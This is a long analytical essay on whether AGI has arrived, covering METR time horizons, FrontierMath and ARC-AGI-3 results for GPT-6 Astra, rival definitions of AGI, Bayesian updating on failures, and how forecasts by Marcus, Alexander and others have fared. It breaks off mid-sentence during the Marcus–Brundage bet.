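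*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs, since models usually work several times faster than people.

METR estimated the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

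According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR had expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of those take a person eight hours or more. Data had also been limited for shorter tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 scored, and a developer could raise its score, even by accident, by training on the topics those tasks covered. A reader correctly replied that the case for rapid growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data, but the newest points on the graph are still the least reliable.

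Critics also object that 50 percent is a low bar, since jobs such as bookkeeping require much higher reliability. But the figure is an average across tasks, and a model can be more reliable on some than on others. On tasks lasting roughly an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those, but users often don't know.

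The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the required success rate matters. Suppose that *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, a value chosen only for simplicity. The model then succeeds 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. To reach 99 percent on 16-hour tasks, its horizon would have to double between six and seven times. That would take about 19 months at 89 days per doubling, or almost four years at seven months per doubling. So if the trend continues, a stricter standard postpones the date by a few years at most.

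The calculation assumes that reliability keeps pace, and METR expects it will, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. But METR hasn't measured a 99 percent horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less than they might seem to. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut is about half a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the faster rate.

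The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Nearly all of them involve software, machine learning or computer security, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR (2026) reports in a note on the measure's limits that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. That matters for Brockman's forecast, which is about using a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

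If these other horizons also double every few months, the lag is again a few years. METR found similar growth in the other fields it examined. But it also found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR compares the people in its tests to new hires, who know little about the project. Such tests leave out much of what an experienced employee knows about colleagues, customers and old decisions, so a longer horizon may not bring a model much closer to doing that person's job.

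### Nearly every problem in FrontierMath

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

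The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI (2026) published a corrected set of 43 problems that June, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some correct early answers may therefore have been marked wrong. But even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent, so the errors can't account for most of the rise.

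Anyone who took the 5 percent as a sign that such mathematics was many years off turned out to be wrong within 14 months. Critics can still reply that these problems have definite answers, and that they expect models to do well in subjects like that. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued in February that general intelligence means coping with unfamiliar environments, and that high scores on a fixed set of tasks are no substitute. The reply is reasonable, but a critic who makes it can no longer cite failures at hard mathematics as evidence about AGI, and has to name a task outside such subjects on which slow progress would count.

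### How far should one failure move a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows where the two sides part. Take someone who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 25 percent and then learns that the best models fail some simple question. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose this person thinks such a failure has a probability of 0.8 if AGI is near, meaning by 2030, and 0.95 if it is further off. The new probability of AGI by 2030 is:

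(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.2 / 0.9125 ≈ 0.22

The forecast drops from 25 to 22 percent, which is hardly worth an argument. Now suppose that the failure has a probability of only 0.3 if AGI is near and 0.9 if it is far:

(0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10

With the same starting point and the same failure, the same person should now say 10 percent. The result differs because the failure was about five-sixths as likely under "near" as under "far" in the first case, and a third as likely in the second.

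People disagree about these likelihoods partly because they define AGI differently. On Brockman's definition, AGI will still make some silly mistakes, so a silly mistake in 2026 is almost as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. Marcus requires AGI to be robust in unfamiliar situations. It would be more surprising to see brittle systems four years before such a machine, so the same mistake should count as stronger evidence that AGI is far off.

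The kind of failure matters too. Somebody will almost certainly find an embarrassing answer whether AGI is near or far, so one more screenshot should barely change anyone's mind. Probabilities closer to the 0.3 and 0.9 would be appropriate for a failure that survived several generations of models despite serious attempts to fix it.

Critics also cannot simply add up failures. Five independent failures, each with a probability of 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.95 if it is not, would lower the forecast of near-term AGI from 25 to about 12 percent. But miscounted letters in five different words probably have the same cause, so they should count as little more than one failure.

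The same reasoning applies to successes. Suppose that near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 by September 2026 had a probability of 0.95 if AGI was near and 0.5 if it was far. Those scores should then raise the forecast that AGI is near from 25 to 39 percent. A skeptic who thinks that models would have mastered checkable mathematics early in any case might replace the 0.5 with 0.9, and the forecast would rise only to 26 percent. The 0.9 is defensible if the skeptic would have given it in July 2025, when the best model solved one problem in twenty.

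## Has AGI already arrived?

On some definitions, AGI has already arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote that current language models had already achieved generality. They expected people to look back on those models as the first true AGIs, much as people now see ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. GPT-4, the leading model that year, couldn't reliably work out how many sisters Alice's brother has when told how many brothers and sisters Alice has. Such failures didn't contradict Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, because they were claiming breadth, and ENIAC was also a poor computer by later standards.

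### Four definitions applied to GPT-5

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known formal definition in 2007. As Quattrociocchi and colleagues summarize it, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Legg and Hutter turned this into a score:

*score* = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could generate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect in one of them, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent still needs to do well in a great many environments to score highly. The formula is of little use for settling whether AGI has arrived, because no procedure can find *K* for every environment and the score rises smoothly, with no point at which AGI begins.

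OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, sets a threshold by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. For instance, a nanny's work counts under this definition but a parent's may not, although both jobs need the same skills.

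*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, proposes a test of cognitive abilities rather than economic effects. To count as AGI, a system must match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing how people's scores on many tests are related. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to qualify.

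| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as what a colleague said yesterday or a new format agreed on earlier in the week. Developers partly compensate by giving models very long inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

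The total depends on several debatable choices. One is equal weighting, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They expect people to grade the systems by hand, so two graders could reach different totals. They also say that full marks represent mastery of everything tested, not just a college education, so many graduates would presumably fall short of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, finds that their definition also doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

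Applied to GPT-5, the four definitions give quite different results.

| Definition | What a system has to do | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a broad range of environments | No pass mark, and nobody can calculate the exact score |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle many kinds of task, including some it wasn't directly trained to do | Passes, as GPT-4 did |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Fails |
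| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas | Fails, with 57 percent |

The verdict under the Charter's definition follows from Brockman's estimate that models before December 2025 could do about 20 percent of a person's tasks.

### Hanna and Bender's objection

Hanna and Bender draw a harsher conclusion from this variety. They argue that people choose definitions to suit their business arrangements or ideology, and use "AGI" to inspire awe, as they used "AI" before overuse in marketing weakened its effect. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of the term. Sutskever used to lead OpenAI's staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion profit test is probably their best example. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject that test, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions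 without being generally intelligent.

Hanna and Bender are right about how executives often use the term, but a term can have several rival definitions and still mean something. Four months after their article, Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition specific enough to test GPT-5 against, and GPT-5 didn't meet it. Hanna and Bender's objection works against anyone who announces AGI without defining it, since nobody can check such a claim, but it can't show that a claim with a definition is false.

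### The essay in Nature

On February 2, 2026, Nature published an essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then drop requirements they consider unfair. They argue that a machine needn't know everything or master every field, because no person does, and that it needn't think the way people do or outperform them. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes, they require only "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and they use clear cases such as human beings to judge how much is sufficient.

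Chen and colleagues divide their evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In an experiment reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The middle tier is expert performance, which includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about practical matters. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which almost no one achieves. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

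They also reply to several objections. They point out that people have false memories, much as models make things up. In response to the objection that models lack bodies, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They compare models that wait for instructions to the Oracle of Delphi, which did the same, and argue that an oracle that always answered correctly would count as intelligent. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

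These replies answer anyone who thinks one flaw disqualifies a system, but they do less to show that models meet the definition Chen and colleagues began with. A system can have impressive breadth and depth and still be unable to do many of the cognitive tasks that people do. GPT-5, for example, solved olympiad-level mathematics but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a similar shift. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, he wrote, but accuse critics of "an anthropocentric bias" for mentioning things humans do with their bodies.

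Thirteen days after the essay credited language models with "competent practical reasoning", Kévin posted his question about the car wash, which some models got wrong. Chen and colleagues could reply that 28.5 percent of people got it wrong too, but the models' mistake makes it harder to treat the practical reasoning part of the middle tier as settled.

### Behavior and what lies behind it

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in Nature and at greater length on Marcus's blog. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI from robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations to success on tests. They point out that people can game such tests. Long before ChatGPT, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges.

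Skeptics also think that behavior alone is the wrong kind of evidence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason abstractly about people. So the right output can come from a process quite unlike the human one, and that process may fail where a person's wouldn't.

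Chen and colleagues had anticipated this. They write that we don't look inside other people's heads before deciding that they understand something, so we shouldn't demand it of machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the best answer to that, also on Daily Nous. When we infer intelligence from what people say, part of our evidence is our knowledge that a human brain produced it. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would converse perfectly without any intelligence.

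Maudlin's table of stored replies proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, though he accepts that nobody could build it, because it would be larger than the visible universe. A language model is vastly smaller, so it can't have stored a reply to everything and must compute many of its replies. Whether to call that "intelligence" is partly a matter of definition, but what matters for forecasts is whether it still works on unfamiliar problems, which people can test.

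Vannacci makes a related objection in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* and in a letter published in Nature. He calls the comparison between minds and models a false symmetry, because people designed the models and know the principles they operate on. But someone can know that engineers trained a model to predict tokens without knowing how it solves a given problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

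Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That figure depends on how fast and how profitably firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also claim that models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but their sources for this date from 2023, so they can't show what a model could do in 2026.

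Salvaggio called the Nature essay's argument circular. In his view, Chen and colleagues rely on functionalism, the theory that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent, but engineers build language models to produce the behavior that functionalists look for.

Salvaggio's essay gives a reason to discount some of the evidence that the models are intelligent. The argument isn't strictly circular, since it doesn't assume that they are. When engineers train a model on people's ratings of its conversation, a pleasant conversation shows mainly that the training worked. Similarly, good marks show little about students who saw the exam paper in advance, and the remedy in both cases is to set new questions. If a model solves a problem written after its training, its engineers couldn't have trained the answer into it directly. So his objection greatly weakens the evidence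 from the Turing test, but only slightly weakens the evidence from new mathematics.

### Brockman, Huang and Marcus on Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people would eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later, Business Today reports, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". He was describing a period and didn't claim that Astra had passed a test its predecessor failed, so his statement would be hard to refute.

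Huang was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on September 6 and crediting Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar company he had used to define AGI on a podcast in March. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

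Marcus also posted his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points. According to Roytburg, Marcus had drawn up the list with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and the two have a bet on it. The list includes laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. On the day of the launch, Marcus had written that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten.

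OpenAI's Charter seems the fairest standard for OpenAI's own president, and the public evidence doesn't show that Astra meets it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives OpenAI's figure of 41.4 percent for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that involve several steps and programs. On a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result compares Astra directly with people, but a system that outperformed them at most paid work would probably do better.

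Artificial Analysis also runs a general index. Live Science reports that Astra tied with Sol at 61 on it, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. So even the claim that Astra was better than other models depended on the choice of tasks.

Some of the skeptics' replies were no more rigorous than the claims. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but Brockman has said that AGI will be bad at some very basic things, so such failures wouldn't refute him. Rebecca Johnson said she didn't believe Astra was AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a reason to call the claim unproven, but it also means nobody can call it false.

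### One model, two scores

Most of the excitement about Astra came from its result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to learn the controls by experimenting, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve every game. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent.

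The score also reflects how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. It is hard to score well by trying everything, because a player who finds the solution that way will have used too many actions.

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both this score and a score of 62.7 percent for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software around the model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

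A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must send back anything the model needs from earlier ones. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could write notes and carry them through the game, but any reasoning it left out of the notes was gone by the next request. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used features OpenAI had designed for its own models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the record when it grew too long.

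ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning Astra did. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's performance, and Astra did far better at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest with the Standard harness. This suggests that losing track of its earlier work held Astra back more than any inability to understand the games. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

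The right score for Astra depends on the comparison. When comparing it with other models, the right score is 62.7 percent, because ARC Prize tests every model with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent Sol scored using the Standard harness. The proper comparison, 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, still shows a very large improvement.

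There is a good case for using the 99.9 percent figure to compare Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The features involved are available to any developer who uses OpenAI's models. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

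The 99.9 percent score is also less unusual than it looked. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored 30.2 percent but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia had built. Anyone who takes a near-perfect score with a custom harness as proof of AGI would have to count Opus 5 as AGI too.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after testing Astra it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. Still, ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone and admitted it had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

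### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit the result. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, finds that the standard has moved in both directions. For decades, whenever a machine mastered something like chess, the field changed the standard to preserve a distinction between people and machines. Now the leading laboratories are trying to remove that distinction. Some older definitions of AGI were met years ago, while others require essential abilities that the models still lack.

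There can be good reasons to change a standard. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Then a program did it mostly by search and could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a bad test and that it was right to drop it. The change is suspicious when someone makes it only after seeing the result and can't say what was wrong with the old test.

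By that measure, skeptics have a fairly good defense over the Turing test, since Marcus and others argued in 2016 that the field should move beyond it, years before any language model could pass. ARC Prize can't be faulted either, because it announced in advance what a perfect score wouldn't mean. But it has replaced its benchmark twice and is planning another. It describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so whenever a model closes one gap, ARC Prize looks for the next. This is a sensible way to do research, but it means that no single result in the series can count as the arrival of AGI.

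*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and advisory firm Forrester, makes this charge against Marcus. It argues that he helped write the 2025 definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, and then switched to a list that includes feats closer to superintelligence. The complaint about the list is fair. Hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and a standard that nearly everyone fails isn't a test for human-level intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the list at the end of 2024, before both the 2025 definition and Astra, so it wasn't a response to either.

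Marcus does not need the harder list either. Nobody appears to have published a score for Astra on the scale he devised with Hendrycks and others, but Forrester itself says that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". If so, Astra would earn few or none of the 10 points for storing long-term memories, so it could not reach 100 percent however well it did on the rest.

Forrester published its own definition of AGI in August 2025 and has since concluded that Astra meets it. To its credit, it wrote the criteria down a year in advance. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. A chess program could satisfy the part about a specific domain, so this standard does not require AGI to be general.

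Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI long before the large laboratories adopted the term, illustrates how the standard for AGI can rise without anyone intending it. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Mere equivalence to an experienced AI researcher counts against superintelligence far more than against human-level ability. Agüera y Arcas complains that people now conflate the two. In his view, generality and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

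The charge fits Huang best. He had an odd definition of AGI in March, and in September he announced that AGI had arrived without mentioning that definition or offering another. The charge fits Brockman less well, because he had said beforehand that AGI would be jagged. But he could have publicly applied the standard in his company's Charter to Astra, and he appealed instead to what it was "not unreasonable to feel".

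## Whose predictions have held up?

Some forecasts in the dispute, unlike Huang's and Brockman's announcements, can be checked against later events. People bet money on a few of them, and the deadlines for several have passed.

### The wall

Marcus's most quoted forecast is the title of his March 10, 2022 essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, the method behind language models, trains neural networks with many layers. The essay was more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

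Marcus gave no date or score, so the fairest test is whether later models kept improving on the measures he listed. They improved on reasoning and common sense. GPT-4, released a year later, correctly answered the cranberry juice question that the essay had used as an example. If the claim was that progress was about to stall, it was wrong. He has a better case on truthfulness, since models still make things up.

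He has since described the essay's point in two other ways. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main claim was that "pure scaling of training data" wouldn't solve reasoning or hallucinations (invented facts). The essay supports both readings, and the one about pure scaling has held up fairly well, because much of the later gain in reasoning came from training models on their own attempts. But both are harder to refute than a claim that progress is hitting a wall. Laboratories change their methods as they scale up, so nobody can observe what pure scaling would have done. The claim about AGI can't be refuted unless scaling actually produces it.

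### Revenue and the "dud"

In August 2023, Marcus wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that the revenue from generative AI "isn't there yet, and might never come". The whole field's revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and he thought OpenAI could have a hard time living up to its $29 billion valuation. He wrote that if other customers became disillusioned as quickly as some early users had, the field could come to "a fairly swift end", at least at valuations like that. Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, he called this his "bet" and wrote that it was perhaps too soon to declare victory.

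*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $20 billion by the end of 2025, more than 20 times what Marcus had reported for the whole field. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about 17 times the figure he had doubted. He had also written that programmers would keep using AI tools, but that coding and cheap copywriting couldn't sustain the valuations. By September 2025, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

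Marcus (2026) argued on November 13, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, that events were proving him right. Over six months, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 percent, Oracle's 35 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, 54 percent. He wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He conceded that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected.

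The falls only weakly support what he wrote in 2023. He measures them from prices far above those he already thought too high, and $1.5 trillion is about 50 times the OpenAI valuation he questioned. He also attributes the change partly to an upheaval in Nvidia's leadership and to a "Blue Wave" in politics, neither of which concerns demand for the product. The slide may still become the crash he predicted, but he was writing while it was still under way.

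Marcus did better on competition and profit. By his account, he warned in August 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead, that companies using similar methods would start price wars and that profits would be hard to make. AI Futures Project, whose members expect AGI much sooner than he does, estimates that the top American companies are within about two months of each other. Marcus says OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes to heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. He adds that Anthropic reportedly spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models.

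The revenue forecast failed, while the profit forecast has held so far. Neither result is much evidence about AGI, because a company can make money on a narrow system, or can lose money on a very capable one by selling it for less than it costs to run.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would be able to follow complicated instructions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". Vitor thought that solving them properly was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building AGI.

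They agreed on five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail.

Alexander declared victory after three months, using images from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluations, had its staff check the pictures. The staff passed only one prompt, so Alexander agreed to wait. The scores in the table come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, plus one from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post.

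| Date | Image model | Judge | Prompts passed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| About December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Forum post | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern Branwen | 5 |

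Branwen, whom both had accepted as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. But Alexander's first guess of a few months was off by more than two years. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were also optimistic, putting the chance of a win during 2023 at 90 percent (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022), but no model won that year.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had himself reported a failure on a prompt that combined a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

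Marcus was right that five prompts can't establish a general ability. But memorization is a weaker explanation for the win, because he also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't one of the five prompts. He predicted that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, so a reasonable test would be whether someone can do the same then.

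### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" in June 2022. A year later, in the podcaster Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he used to think it would take hundreds of years to build anything remotely like a human mind. Now he thought machines might soon eclipse humanity, though he was torn over whether "soon" meant five years or 20. He said his core beliefs were collapsing.

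Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He also did not come to admire the models. Within days, he published an essay in The Atlantic about a text GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he called "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). Finding a system's writing shallow is consistent with fearing what its successors will do.

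He was most surprised that so much could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel one way while the model computes a single token, but the model also takes the text it has already written as input, and he may have been surprised partly because he left out that loop.

His old estimate of hundreds of years hasn't been tested, and "five years" was one of several guesses, so neither can be judged right or wrong yet. His reversal mostly shows that his earlier confidence deserved little weight. Anyone who cited him as an authority against GPT-3 in 2022 needs a reason for dismissing his opinion in 2023.

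### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most carefully specified forecast in the dispute is Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, made on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
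3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
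7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

They regard the first four as tasks one might expect ordinary adults to manage and the next two as expert work. The other four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robotics.

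Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. A panel that both men accept will decide, which may take months. A task counts if AI could feasibly do it at modest cost, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Ten separate specialized systems wouldn't qualify, though some tailoring is allowed. For the last task, a later clarification requires the AI to get all 20 papers in a test right.

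Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, for charities of the winner's choice. At those odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, *q*, satisfies:

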